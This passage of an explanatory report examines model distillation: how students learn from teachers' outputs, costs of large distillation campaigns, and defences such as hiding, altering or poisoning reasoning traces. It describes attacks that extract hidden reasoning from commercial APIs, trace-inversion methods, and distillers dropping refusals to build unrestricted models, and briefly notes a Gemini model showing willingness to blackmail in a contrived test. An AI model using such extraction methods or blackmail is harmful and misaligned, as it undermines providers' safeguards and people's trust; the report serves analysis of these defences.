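p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ exp(z_j/T)

where T, the temperature, is 1 in normal use and higher during distillation. The student computes its own probabilities q_i at the same temperature, and training minimises −Σ p_i log q_i. That quantity equals the randomness of the teacher's distribution, which the student cannot change, plus a measure of the gap between the two distributions called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The gap is zero only when the student gives every option the teacher's probability, so a perfect student would be indistinguishable from its teacher on those inputs, though its weights might be entirely different.

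An outsider who sees only a model's text gets a noisier signal than one who also sees its probabilities, and may need many more queries. Suppose a teacher model would continue a sentence with "off" 20 per cent of the time. An outsider who sees the probabilities can learn this from one query. With text alone, they would need to sample the continuation about 6,100 times to estimate the figure to within one percentage point either way with 95 per cent confidence. An option with a probability of one in a million would almost never appear.

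In practice, withholding probabilities protects a language model's behaviour much less than it protects its last layer. A student model doesn't need the exact probabilities after any one sentence, because it learns from what millions of sentences have in common. For many tasks, a competitor also mostly wants the teacher's most likely answer. Someone copying the ability to write working programs, for example, doesn't need the probabilities of programs the teacher didn't write.

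### Limits on what a student can copy

The KL divergence heavily penalises a student model for giving almost no probability to something the teacher might write. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) explain in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* that a student too small to match the teacher's whole distribution therefore spreads its probability too widely, and produces text the teacher would hardly ever write. Reversing the divergence makes the student concentrate on text to which the teacher gives high probability, but reduces variety. It also requires the teacher's probabilities for the student's own choices, which an outsider rarely has.

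A student's size also limits how well it can follow a correct argument. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave students the first 25, 50 or 75 per cent of a verified solution and asked them to finish it. Across 1,000 solutions, a student with 0.6 billion weights had a success rate of 71 per cent, compared with 92 per cent for one with 4 billion. Most of the difference came from solutions that had been hard for the smallest student to continue. A developer with a large model can therefore use answers that would be of little use to a model small enough to run on a phone.

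The choice of prompts also limits what can be recovered, because training closes the gap only on inputs like those the student has seen. Hinton and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits. They removed every 3 from the material used for distillation, and the student still recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test after the researchers corrected its bias against that answer. When they kept only 7s and 8s, it got 13.2 per cent of the test wrong even with a similar correction. The student could learn about 3s because the teacher's probabilities for other digits included small amounts for "3". Labels alone would not have contained this information, so the experiment overstates what an outsider who receives only text could learn. Such an outsider also has to choose prompts that draw on the skills they want to copy, since a skill that none of the prompts use may not transfer.

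A student's errors can also build up. A student that trains on the teacher's text always continues from a good beginning, but when it works alone it has to continue from its own text, mistakes included. Agarwal and colleagues describe how an early error can cascade through the rest of the output. Suppose, for illustration, that a student goes wrong once in every thousand tokens and never recovers. The chance that it finishes a 2,000-token answer without a slip is 0.999 to the power of 2,000, or about 14 per cent. Real students can recover from some slips, but they do not learn how from flawless examples.

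The remedy is on-policy distillation, in which the student trains on text it has written itself. The student answers a prompt x with a text y, the teacher supplies its probabilities at every position in y, and training reduces the divergence D at those positions:

minimise the average of D(p_T ‖ p_S) over x from the prompts and y from the student

In ordinary distillation, the training text comes from the teacher or from a fixed collection. In on-policy distillation, the student trains on text it generates itself, so it learns what the teacher would have done next after the student's own mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues found that this roughly doubled the improvement from distillation on summarising, translation and arithmetic. The student must already write passably for the method to work. According to *Exploring and Enhancing the Transfer of Distribution in Knowledge Distillation* (2024),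 training on a poor student's own text can make the results worse, in part because the teacher is scoring text unlike anything it was trained on.

A laboratory that owns both models can do all this easily. *Typhoon-S* (2026), a recipe for adapting language models to Thai, uses on-policy distillation with the teacher's complete probabilities, and describes a lighter version that keeps only those of the most likely tokens. An outsider needs the provider to score text that its model did not write. Carlini and colleagues mention that OpenAI once did this by returning probabilities for the tokens in a customer's prompt, but later stopped. The change made their attack on the last layer more expensive and removed information that on-policy distillation depends on.

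Researchers have since looked for substitutes that need only text. *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) summarises several, such as having the teacher finish what the student began or score the student's attempt against a rubric. In the paper's own method, the student asks the teacher for advice while working on a task, then trains to manage without it, using its successful advised attempts as a guide. A student with 4 billion weights improved from 45 to 60 per cent on a set of computer tasks. Its teacher scored 81 per cent, and reinforcement learning without a teacher reached 54, so advice accounts for only part of the gain. Hiding the teacher's probabilities makes on-policy distillation clumsier and probably weaker, but does not prevent it.

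### What a large distillation campaign would buy

The quantity of answers matters as well as their quality. In its post on distillation, Anthropic attributes about 16 million exchanges with its models to the three Chinese companies it accuses, but it does not say how long the answers were. The calculation here assumes an average of 2,000 output tokens, which is long for a chat reply and short for a programming session, and a price of $25 per million output tokens. It ignores discounts, flat-rate subscriptions and the cost of the prompts, which can exceed that of the answers in long sessions.

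On those assumptions, 16 million exchanges produce 32 billion tokens and cost about $800,000. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* reports that DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens to pre-train V3. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The answers amount to about 0.2 per cent of DeepSeek's total. The length of the answers is the weakest assumption, so the table shows results for different lengths.

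| Assumed output tokens per exchange | Total tokens | Cost at $25 per million | Share of V3's pre-training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8 billion | $200,000 | 0.05% |
| 2,000 | 32 billion | $800,000 | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 160 billion | $4 million | 1.1% |

Even with the longest answers, distilled text comes to only about one per cent of V3's training tokens. That small share does not prove that distilled text is unimportant, because a token from a strong teacher's worked solution may well teach more than a token from a random web page. The better argument is that nobody would build a base model from distilled text while ordinary text is so much cheaper. Buying 14.8 trillion tokens, as many as V3 was trained on, from a teacher at $25 per million would cost $370 million, about 67 times the $5.5 million that V3's computing cost. It would also take 7.4 billion exchanges of 2,000 tokens each,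 more than 460 times what Anthropic reported, and the buyer would still have to pay for the computing to train on them.

The same 16 million exchanges are a very large amount of data for the later stages of training. The supervised fine-tuning in *Typhoon-S* included 200,000 general examples and 40,000 for Thai. A developer could discard 98 per cent of the 16 million exchanges and still have 320,000, more than those two sets combined.

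A model's outputs can refine a strong base model but cannot replace building one, at least at these volumes and prices. The base supplies the knowledge of language and the world that the student needs to learn from the teacher's answers, the capacity to continue the teacher's arguments, and the fluency to learn from its own attempts. A rival laboratory that already has such a base stands to gain the most from distillation. Someone starting from nothing would gain little from the same answers, but few people have to start from nothing, because anyone can download an open-weight model and pay only for the teacher's answers and the computing to fine-tune on them.

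## Training experiments on what a student gains from a stronger model

Interpreting a student's score after distillation requires knowing its score before training, the teacher's score, and the score of an identical student trained for just as long on material from another source. Published experiments nearly always report the student's earlier score, and many report the teacher's. Few include a student trained without the teacher, and without one it is hard to say how much the teacher contributed.

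### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months developers were fine-tuning open models on its answers and reporting near parity. Vicuna's developers claimed it had 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether the similarity was more than superficial. Their student models were a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion weights and two of Meta's LLaMA models, with 7 and 13 billion. They trained these on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online, which they could collect without access to OpenAI's interface.

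About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written which. They rated about 70 per cent of the students' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on multiple-choice exam questions, factual questions and short programming tasks, students trained on the conversations scored no better than before, and sometimes worse. Adding more conversations did not raise these scores, but starting from a larger LLaMA did.

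The crowd workers had mostly been judging style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the untuned LLaMA also wrote a list 13 per cent of the time, the most heavily trained student 81 per cent, and ChatGPT itself, given the same prompt again, 83 per cent. In one example, the prompt asked how one machine-learning method improves on another. Like ChatGPT, the student wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but it got the content entirely wrong.

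Narrow imitation worked much better than broad imitation. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, one of the factual tests. The untuned 13-billion-weight LLaMA got 20 per cent of that test right. It got 15 per cent after training on the broad conversations and 27 per cent after training on the 6,000 targeted examples, while ChatGPT got 31 per cent. A competitor who wants one skill therefore needs far fewer answers than one who wants everything the teacher can do.

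Gudibande and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to use what it already learned in pre-training, so a company with a large lead in its base model has little to fear from imitators. They noted that they had trained only on finished answers and had never used the teacher to score the students' own attempts. They also thought that better-chosen prompts might work better than conversations found on the web.

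### Reasoning traces as training data

Late in 2024 developers began to offer models that write reasoning traces. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking returned its trace through the API, and Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used it as a teacher in *s1*. They sent it 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and the sciences, and kept 1,000 of the resulting examples. For most of that set they dropped any question that either of two Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, could already solve. They then drew from 50 subject areas and favoured questions with long traces. Fine-tuning a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on the 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours.

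The hardest test was the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest with 30 problems. The Qwen model solved 8 (26.7 per cent) before training and 15 (50 per cent) afterwards. Its score rose to 17 (56.7 per cent) when the software suppressed the model's stopping signal and inserted the word "Wait", after which the model often found a mistake. Those two additional correct answers came from the extra reasoning, not from anything Gemini had supplied. Gemini itself solved 18 (60 per cent).

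An automatic grader judged only 53.6 per cent of Gemini's 1,000 solutions correct. The student improved anyway, so it probably learned more from how Gemini worked than from its conclusions. A thousand examples can't teach much mathematics, so the Qwen model probably already had most of it from pre-training and learned from the traces to work at length and check itself. This account of fine-tuning, which Gudibande and colleagues had used to explain a failure, would also explain s1's success.

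Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 doctoral-level science questions, support the same conclusion, because these questions depend more on knowledge. The student's score rose from 49.0 to 59.6 per cent. OpenAI's o1-preview, which the student had beaten by 12 points on the AIME, scored 73.3 per cent.

Other developers were training students of the same size on traces from different teachers. Muennighoff and colleagues collected these students' scores, mostly from the developers' own reports.

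| Student (32 billion weights) | Teacher | Training examples | AIME 2024, student / teacher | GPQA Diamond, student / teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1-32B | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 56.7 / 60.0 | 59.6 / not tested |
| Sky-T1 | QwQ-32B-preview | 17,000 | 43.3 / 50.0 | 56.8 / 54.5 |
| Bespoke-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 17,000 | 63.3 / 79.8 | 58.1 / 71.5 |
| DeepSeek's distilled model | DeepSeek-R1 | 800,000 | 72.6 / 79.8 | 62.1 / 71.5 |

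R1 is the reasoning model that DeepSeek released with open weights in January 2025. DeepSeek's student, a Qwen model trained on R1's outputs, closed about 86 per cent of the gap between the untuned Qwen model's score and R1's on the AIME, a mathematics contest, but only 58 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. The student learned more of R1's way of working through contest problems than of its scientific knowledge.

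According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the successor to s1 replaced Gemini's traces with traces from R1, which Muennighoff and colleagues considered the better model. The recipe also no longer depended on Google's interface, since nobody can withdraw R1 from people who have downloaded it.

A good teacher doesn't have to be a large model. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) gave a teacher with only 7 billion weights both problems and their solutions, and trained it to explain how to get from one to the other. The teacher earned a reward when its explanation helped a student model make sense of the solution. Students trained on these explanations did better on competition and graduate-level problems than students trained on traces from models orders of magnitude larger. This suggests that frontier traces are less special as training data than they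 might seem. But the method requires existing solutions, and a competitor would most want a frontier model's help with problems without written solutions.

### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

A student model without a teacher can develop its own methods through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek compared this approach with distillation in its 2025 report on R1. It ran reinforcement learning on Qwen's 32-billion-weight base model for more than 10,000 steps, using problems in mathematics, programming and science. The resulting model scored 47.0 per cent on the AIME and 55.0 per cent on GPQA Diamond, while the model fine-tuned on R1's output scored 72.6 and 62.1 per cent. DeepSeek concluded that distillation improves a small model more than reinforcement learning does and uses less computing, but that advancing beyond the existing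 frontier may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

The comparison overstates the advantage of distillation because it leaves out the cost of training R1. DeepSeek had already paid for reinforcement learning on its much larger V3 base model, and the small student benefited from that work for the cost of a fine-tuning run. Providers of closed models complain that outsiders who distill their models benefit in the same way, though DeepSeek owned both the teacher and the student.

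There may be a deeper reason why the student did worse on its own. According to The Decoder, researchers at Tsinghua University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University found that reinforcement learning made a model more likely to get an answer right at the first attempt but did not let it solve problems that its base model could not. If they are right, a student practising alone can only strengthen solutions it would sometimes have found anyway, whereas a teacher's trace can contain one it would never have found. However, *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary* notes that comparisons of reinforcement learning and distillation conflict, and argues that this obscures what makes frontier traces valuable. DeepSeek's results come from one base model and one training budget, and a longer run of reinforcement learning might have narrowed the gap.

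### Students of commercial models in 2026

In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tested how much a small model could learn from three commercial models that returned only reasoning summaries with their answers: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The student was Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, which has 3 billion weights. The tests were GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. The table gives the student's percentage of correct answers, averaged over three runs. The last row comes from a separate experiment in which the same student learned from the full reasoning traces of an open model with 7 billion weights.

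| What the student trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.76 | 1.01 |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.43 | 11.25 |
| Output of Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75 | 12.09 |
| Output of Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57 | 16.33 |
| Output of GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78 | 14.83 |
| Full traces of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | about 57 | 15.17 |

The jump on GSM8K makes sense given what the student has to do. In a typical problem, an aeroplane has 12 rows of eight seats, passengers may use three quarters of them, and the student must work out how many stay empty. A student trained on questions and final answers has to do all the arithmetic in a single pass through its weights to produce "24". A student trained on worked solutions first writes that there are 96 seats, then that 72 are in use, then that 24 are empty, and can use each number it has written in the next calculation. No step is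 hard, even for a small model, and GSM8K problems need only a few.

Training on questions and answers is a useful control because it also teaches a model what kind of reply the test expects. Some of the student's early answers may have gone unrecognised because they were in the wrong form, but that can't explain the rise from 3.43 per cent to more than 50 per cent.

On MATH, training on the commercial models' output raised the student's score by one to five points over training on questions and answers alone. MATH problems have harder steps and usually more of them, so a small student has more chances to go wrong. The student's size and its roughly 5,000 training problems seem likelier to have limited its score than missing detail in the summaries. With full traces, the same student reached only 15.17 per cent, although its teacher scored 61.78 (last row of the table).

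The starting score also calls for caution, because 0.76 per cent surely understates what the model could do. A model that reaches 50 per cent on GSM8K after three passes through some 5,000 examples must already have known a good deal of arithmetic. Allouah and colleagues do not explain the score, but it may be low only because an untuned model tends to continue a text instead of answering a question. GSM8K includes worked solutions written by people, and training a student on those would have shown how much of the gain required a commercial teacher.

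*What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026) reports one experiment, in finance, that compared learning from a teacher with learning from one's own output. Students trained on the output of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model, improved at financial reasoning, but a student trained on its own output reached the same score. The work comes from CTGT, which sells AI to financial firms and has an interest in showing that customers don't need a Chinese teacher. Still, where a model can teach itself a skill equally well, a provider loses very little by letting others train on its answers. Without the self-trained student as a control, the whole gain would have appeared to come from the teacher.

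### OpenAI's test of cyber skills

School mathematics is convenient to measure, but the security case for protecting weights rests on skills such as finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, describes an experiment on those skills. Every run began from the same pretrained student. In the baseline, the student learned from what a customer can normally see: the final responses, the reasoning summaries and the model's interactions with software tools. In the other condition, it had the teacher's exact reasoning traces. The teacher's tasks were in programming and defensive security.

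Okdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the student with the exact traces usually did better after supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI then trained both students further. After that, the student with exact traces led only when it could spend the largest amount of computing tested on reasoning about a problem, and the other student did better with less computing. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* carries an agency report that identifies the further training as reinforcement learning. It mentions that the advantage persisted at higher computing budgets but omits the reversal at lower ones. Neither account gives scores, so they don't show how large the differences were.

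OpenAI takes the results to suggest that protecting its reasoning can limit the transfer of cyberattack capabilities. That is a fair reading of the first stage, but the case is weaker after reinforcement learning. A competitor with enough chips to run that step could do as well or better, for most computing budgets, with material that any paying customer sees. But an attacker looking for a serious flaw in well-defended software would presumably use as much computing as possible, and the exact traces still helped at large budgets, possibly because they had taught the student long chains of reasoning that help only when it has room to finish them.

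The experiment measures what exact traces add to visible output, not what visible output gives a student compared with having no teacher. Both students could have gained a great deal of skill from the teacher and ended up close together. A small difference between them would therefore show that hiding the traces achieves little, but it would not show how much capability leaks in total.

OpenAI's reason for running the study is arguably more worrying than its result. OpenAI wants to sell help with programming and defensive security, but a student model trained on many harmless outputs of these kinds may learn skills that also work for attack. If so, a provider can pass on a dangerous skill even if it refuses every dangerous request, because the person collecting the data never has to make one.

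### Whether any student has caught up with its teacher

None of these experiments shows a student clearly overtaking its teacher. The s1 model came closest, solving 17 of 30 AIME problems while its teacher, Gemini, solved 18. Chance can easily move a score on so few problems by nine percentage points, so the two models might be equal, or either might be better. Larger tests would have reduced this uncertainty, but errors in Google's API prevented Muennighoff and colleagues from scoring Gemini on the two they gave the student.

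Sky-T1 scored higher than its teacher on GPQA Diamond, by 56.8 per cent to 54.5, but the gap is about five questions out of 198, again within the range of chance. Sky-T1 scored lower on the AIME and on a 500-problem version of MATH, where it trailed by eight points. CTGT reports that its tuned version of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b beat Kimi K3, a much more expensive Chinese model, by 83.61 per cent to 81.93 on a test of financial reasoning. But the Chinese teacher in that study was DeepSeek V4 Flash, so the tuned model beat a competitor on a test that favoured it.

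Gudibande and colleagues expected something like this, since a model that learns only by imitation can hardly do better than what it imitates. This limit applies only to imitation, and a developer can follow it with reinforcement learning, take answers from several teachers, or let the student reason for longer, as the s1 team did by adding "Wait". Interconnects' example of Claude Sonnet outranking Opus is weak evidence of what outsiders can do, because Anthropic had Opus's weights and hidden reasoning traces.

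For security, overtaking is also the wrong threshold, since a student used for harm only has to be good enough for the job.

### Small students and familiar tests

Apart from CTGT's largest, the students in the published experiments have between 1.5 billion and 32 billion weights, whereas DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion. Li and colleagues found that larger students can follow more of a teacher's arguments, so these experiments may understate what a large laboratory gains from each answer. They may also overstate it, because small students start far behind their teachers, where gains come easily. A laboratory whose own model already solves most of the problems that a rival's answers cover would have much less left to learn.

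Nobody has published a controlled training run that starts from a near-frontier base model and uses a rival's commercial model as the teacher, though this case matters most for policy. The laboratories able to do this have the best evidence, but they have good reason not to publish it because they would be documenting a breach of the rival's terms of service.

Some of s1's gain on the 2024 AIME may also be better recall of problems in its base model's pre-training data. The exam took place in early February 2024, and Alibaba released the base model, a version of Qwen, that September. Muennighoff and colleagues removed training examples that shared word sequences with the test questions, but they could not clean the data Alibaba had already used. Gudibande and colleagues raised the same concern about ChatGPT. Its scores may have been too high for this reason, which would have made its students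 look further behind than they were.

GSM8K dates from 2021 and is now so easy that it no longer separates good teachers from excellent ones. In *The Distillation Game*, the students of the three commercial models scored within about three points of one another, and the student of an open model with 7 billion weights scored slightly higher than any of them. A strong teacher's advantage would show up on harder problems, but the 3-billion-weight student could barely learn those.

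OpenAI's study avoids several of these faults. The teacher's traces were authentic, the students were identical at the start, and the test concerned a skill that governments worry about. But outsiders cannot repeat the study, because they would need the traces that OpenAI is trying to keep from them. Independent researchers can copy the design with an open-weight teacher, whose full traces are available, although that teacher would be somewhat weaker.

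### Whether safeguards transfer with skills

OpenAI shares Anthropic's concern that distilled models will lack the teacher's safeguards. A student model does not inherit classifiers or account bans, because they are not in the text it trains on, but it may learn to refuse requests if that text includes the teacher's refusals.

As Gudibande and colleagues added ChatGPT conversations to the training data in their 2023 imitation experiment, their students wrote less toxic text and learned to decline questionable requests much as ChatGPT did. The conversations came from ordinary users, so they presumably included many refusals. Someone collecting data to build an unrestricted model would leave the refusals out.

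Two experiments from 2026 gave conflicting results on whether leaving them out is enough. CTGT's experiment concerned censorship, a habit its researchers did not want. Over 76 pairs of questions, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 45 points higher for censorship on questions sensitive to the Chinese government than on matched control questions. The students that Yu and colleagues trained on its output were no more censored than their American base model, even though their financial reasoning improved.

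Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, found that unwanted behaviour is hard to filter out of training data. Working on interpretability at Google DeepMind, they studied traits that appeared in Gemini after supervised fine-tuning, such as confusion about the date and a willingness to resort to blackmail in a highly contrived test. Both came largely from the model that had written the fine-tuning examples. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the responses removed the behaviour, but deleting the same prompts from the training data did not. Other examples that looked harmless evidently carried the trait too.

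The difference may lie in the data. CTGT's students trained for a financial task, which reveals little about how a model treats Chinese politics. They also came from a different model family than their teacher. Engels and Nanda looked at general fine-tuning, which touches on almost everything a model does. A distiller who collects a broad range of answers from a cautious model might therefore unintentionally pass on some of its caution to the student. This would be weak protection, because anyone who holds the student's weights can fine-tune the caution away.

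No experiment has yet tested the case that worries providers most, in which a student trains only on answers a frontier model was willing to give and is then given requests the frontier model refuses. OpenAI's cyber benchmarks come close, but they measure whether the student can do such tasks, and a student that can do them may still refuse.

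## Experiments on hiding, altering or marking the outputs

A provider would lose much less to distillation if it could sell a model's answers without giving away what makes them good training data. Researchers have tried to do this by hiding the model's reasoning, by altering its text so that a student model learns badly from it, and by marking the text so that the provider can later recognise a student trained on it. They usually measure both how well a student does after training on the protected text and how accurate that text still is for customers, because a defence can easily hurt the student by making the answers much worse for customers too.

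### Hiding the reasoning

Most providers already hide the reasoning trace. Customers get the same answer as before but can't check the reasoning behind it, and OpenAI still bills them for the hidden tokens.

Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, tested nine defences using a teacher with 14 billion weights and a student with 7 billion, both from Alibaba's Qwen family. The student trained on the teacher's responses to 10,000 prompts in mathematics, programming and general writing. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, fell from 68.4 per cent before training to 31.4 per cent after training on only the final answers. Training on answers without the working teaches a model to skip steps it needs.

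The same defence did not work for programming. On HumanEval+, a test of short Python functions, the student trained on bare answers scored 93.9 per cent, against 94.5 per cent before training. Jiang suggests that code contains its own reasoning, so a student can learn the method from the finished function. If so, hiding the trace would protect least where the output itself shows the method, as in programming, which is one of the main things that providers sell.

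The mathematics result probably also exaggerates the effect of hiding the reasoning. Stripping out the reasoning cut the teacher's own score on MATH-500 from 78.4 to 12.6 per cent, which Jiang takes as a sign that the defence hurts customers as much as distillers. But the stripping happened after the teacher had finished, so it can't have made the teacher worse at mathematics. The program searched each response for cues such as "the answer is" or an equals sign and kept what it identified as the result, and it probably lost or garbled many correct answers. If so, the student trained on damaged answers as well, which would explain part of its fall to 31.4 per cent. A commercial provider sends the whole final answer, often with some explanation.

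A distiller can also try to fill in the missing steps. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, call this trace inversion. They trained an inversion model on the output of an open-weight reasoning model, whose traces anyone can read, until it could write a long trace leading from a question to a given answer. They gave the inversion model answers and summaries from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, and trained students on the traces it wrote. Collecting 10,000 responses from GPT-5.4 mini cost $173. The table gives the students' scores on MATH-500 when the inversion model had learned from DeepSeek's R1.

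| Training material | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1 | 71.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 13.0 | 68.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers | 16.4 | 19.8 |
| Traces reconstructed from those summaries, with the answers | 52.4 | 76.0 |
| R1's own published traces and answers | 59.6 | 72.2 |

The Llama student scored 42.1 per cent before this training, 52.4 per cent after training on reconstructed traces, and 16.4 per cent after training on the summaries and answers alone. The reconstructed traces therefore raised its score by about ten points. Most of the 36-point difference between the two trained versions arose because training on the summaries and answers alone lowered the score. R1's traces, which are free, would have raised it more than the reconstructions did. The Qwen student, however, gained about four points more from the reconstructions than from R1's traces.

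GPT-5.4 mini was also an odd choice of model to copy, since it scored 91.4 per cent on MATH-500 and R1 scored 91.6, so someone who already has R1 has little to gain from it in mathematics. A fairer test of what the closed model contributed used an inversion model that had learned only from a weak reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights. On JEEBench, a set of physics, chemistry and mathematics problems, the Qwen student scored 28.3 per cent untrained, 19.7 per cent after training on the weak model's own traces, and 31.6 per cent after training on reconstructions from GPT-5.4 mini's output. The closed model's answers and summaries must have supplied something that the weak model lacked. But the Llama student barely improved with the same training, from 16.6 per cent to 16.8. Neither student improved on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, after training on any of the reconstructions from GPT-5.4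 mini.

The effect of scale is more worrying for providers. The Qwen student scored 67.0 per cent on MATH-500 with 5,000 queries, below its untrained score, but 80.8 per cent with 15,000. Even 15,000 queries is a small number for a company that wants to copy a rival.

Zhang and colleagues also found that, at least for small students, a reconstruction does not have to match the original reasoning to be useful for training. They treated R1 as if its traces were secret, then compared the reconstructions with the real ones. Reconstructions by the inversion model trained on the weak model overlapped only partly with R1's wording. In several comparisons, students trained on reconstructions by an inversion model that had learned from R1 itself did better than students trained on R1's real traces. The Qwen student, for instance, scored 74.4 per cent with the reconstructions and 72.2 per cent with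 the originals. This is probably because real traces include wrong turns, while a model that starts from the answer writes a clean path to it. A distiller therefore needs a good explanation of the answer, which may be easier to obtain than the model's actual reasoning.

### Keeping hidden reasoning hidden

Hiding a reasoning trace also depends on the serving interface keeping it secret. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, an August 2026 paper by Panfilov and colleagues, showed that outsiders could recover hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, the researchers could no longer do so after the companies acknowledged their report. OpenAI still had to bring partner-hosted versions of its models up to the same standard.

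In November 2026 OpenAI published results from testing its newer safeguards with automated attacks that adapted to its models' responses. The tests used six attacker models, according to Okdiario. Attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning that the model was producing in the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent, according to Asianet Newsable.

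These are large improvements, but OpenAI chose the attacks, ran them and reported the results itself. An independent test would be much stronger evidence, since Panfilov and colleagues came from outside and found a weakness that three companies had missed. The remaining 0.9 per cent may also matter to someone with many accounts. The s1 student model was trained on 1,000 traces. If each percentage is the chance that a single attempt works, collecting that many would have taken about 4,400 attempts against the old safeguards and would take about 111,000 against the new ones. So many attempts would be conspicuous, and OpenAI would probably ban many of the accounts, but the total is still small beside the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to three companies.

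The protection may also make the service worse for ordinary customers. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI added checks to hold back streamed text that might expose reasoning. Such checks will sometimes stop harmless text, and the success rate of attacks doesn't measure how often this happens.

OpenAI's study of cyber skills complicates the case for hiding reasoning traces. After reinforcement learning, student models trained on exact traces kept their advantage over those trained on visible output only at the largest computing budget. Even a provider that blocks all access to its traces still has to worry about leaking capability through answers, summaries and tool use.

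### Altering the text

A provider could instead show an altered version of the reasoning that is still easy to read but makes poor training data for other models. If this worked, providers could let customers see the reasoning again.

Jiang tried some crude versions. One used a second model to reword each response, and another replaced a share of the responses with plausible but wrong ones. The table shows the strongest setting of each, along with two ways of withholding text. MT-Bench is a set of 80 conversations that another model grades out of ten. The last column is the average fall in the teacher's own scores on the three tests, which represents the loss of quality for customers.

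| What the student trained on | MATH-500 | HumanEval+ | MT-Bench | Cost to customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.4 | 94.5 | 8.04 | |
| Unaltered responses | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | none |
| Freely reworded responses | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8.41 | 7.0% |
| Responses with 30% deliberately wrong | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 | 9.8% |
| Responses cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 8.10 | 4.6% |
| Final answers only | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 | 31.1% |

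Sending only final answers harmed the student most, lowering its average score by 19 per cent compared with training on unaltered responses. None of the other eight defences lowered it by more than 4 per cent. Giving wrong answers harmed customers more than the student. When 30 per cent of responses contained errors, the teacher's mathematics score fell by nearly a quarter, but the student's hardly changed.

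The first two rows of the table make most of this ranking hard to interpret, however. The student did no better on mathematics or programming after training on unaltered responses than before, so the defences had no gain to block. The experiment can show that a defence harms the student, as bare answers did, but not whether rewording would prevent learning when the original responses would have improved the student. It is doubtful that rewording would, because a correct solution in different words is still correct, as Jiang points out.

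More ambitious defences try to work out which text a student would learn most from, then make the teacher less likely to produce it. Savani and colleagues proposed one in 2025 called antidistillation sampling. The provider doesn't know what model a distiller will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in. While the teacher writes, the software estimates how much each possible next token would help the stand-in improve, and makes the helpful ones less likely. Allouah and colleagues express the idea as

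p_released(y) ∝ p_teacher(y) × e^(−λ·v(y))

where v(y) is the value of the text y to a student and λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose that the teacher would write a clear worked step 60 per cent of the time and a roundabout one 40 per cent of the time. If the clear step has a value of 1, the roundabout one a value of 0, and λ is 1, the released model writes the clear step only 36 per cent of the time.

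Calculating v this way is slow because the software has to estimate at every token how training would change the stand-in. Allouah and colleagues offer a faster version called product of experts. It treats text as valuable if it is much more likely under the teacher than under the stand-in, so v(y) = log p_teacher(y) − log p_stand-in(y). Substituting this into the formula gives a blend of the two models, p_teacher(y)^(1−λ) × p_stand-in(y)^λ, which requires only the probabilities from each.

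These defences give customers odd text as well as less accurate answers. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, found traces from antidistillation sampling that switched language in the middle of an English problem or broke into fragments, yet still ended with the right answer. Such traces would pass a test that scores only final answers.

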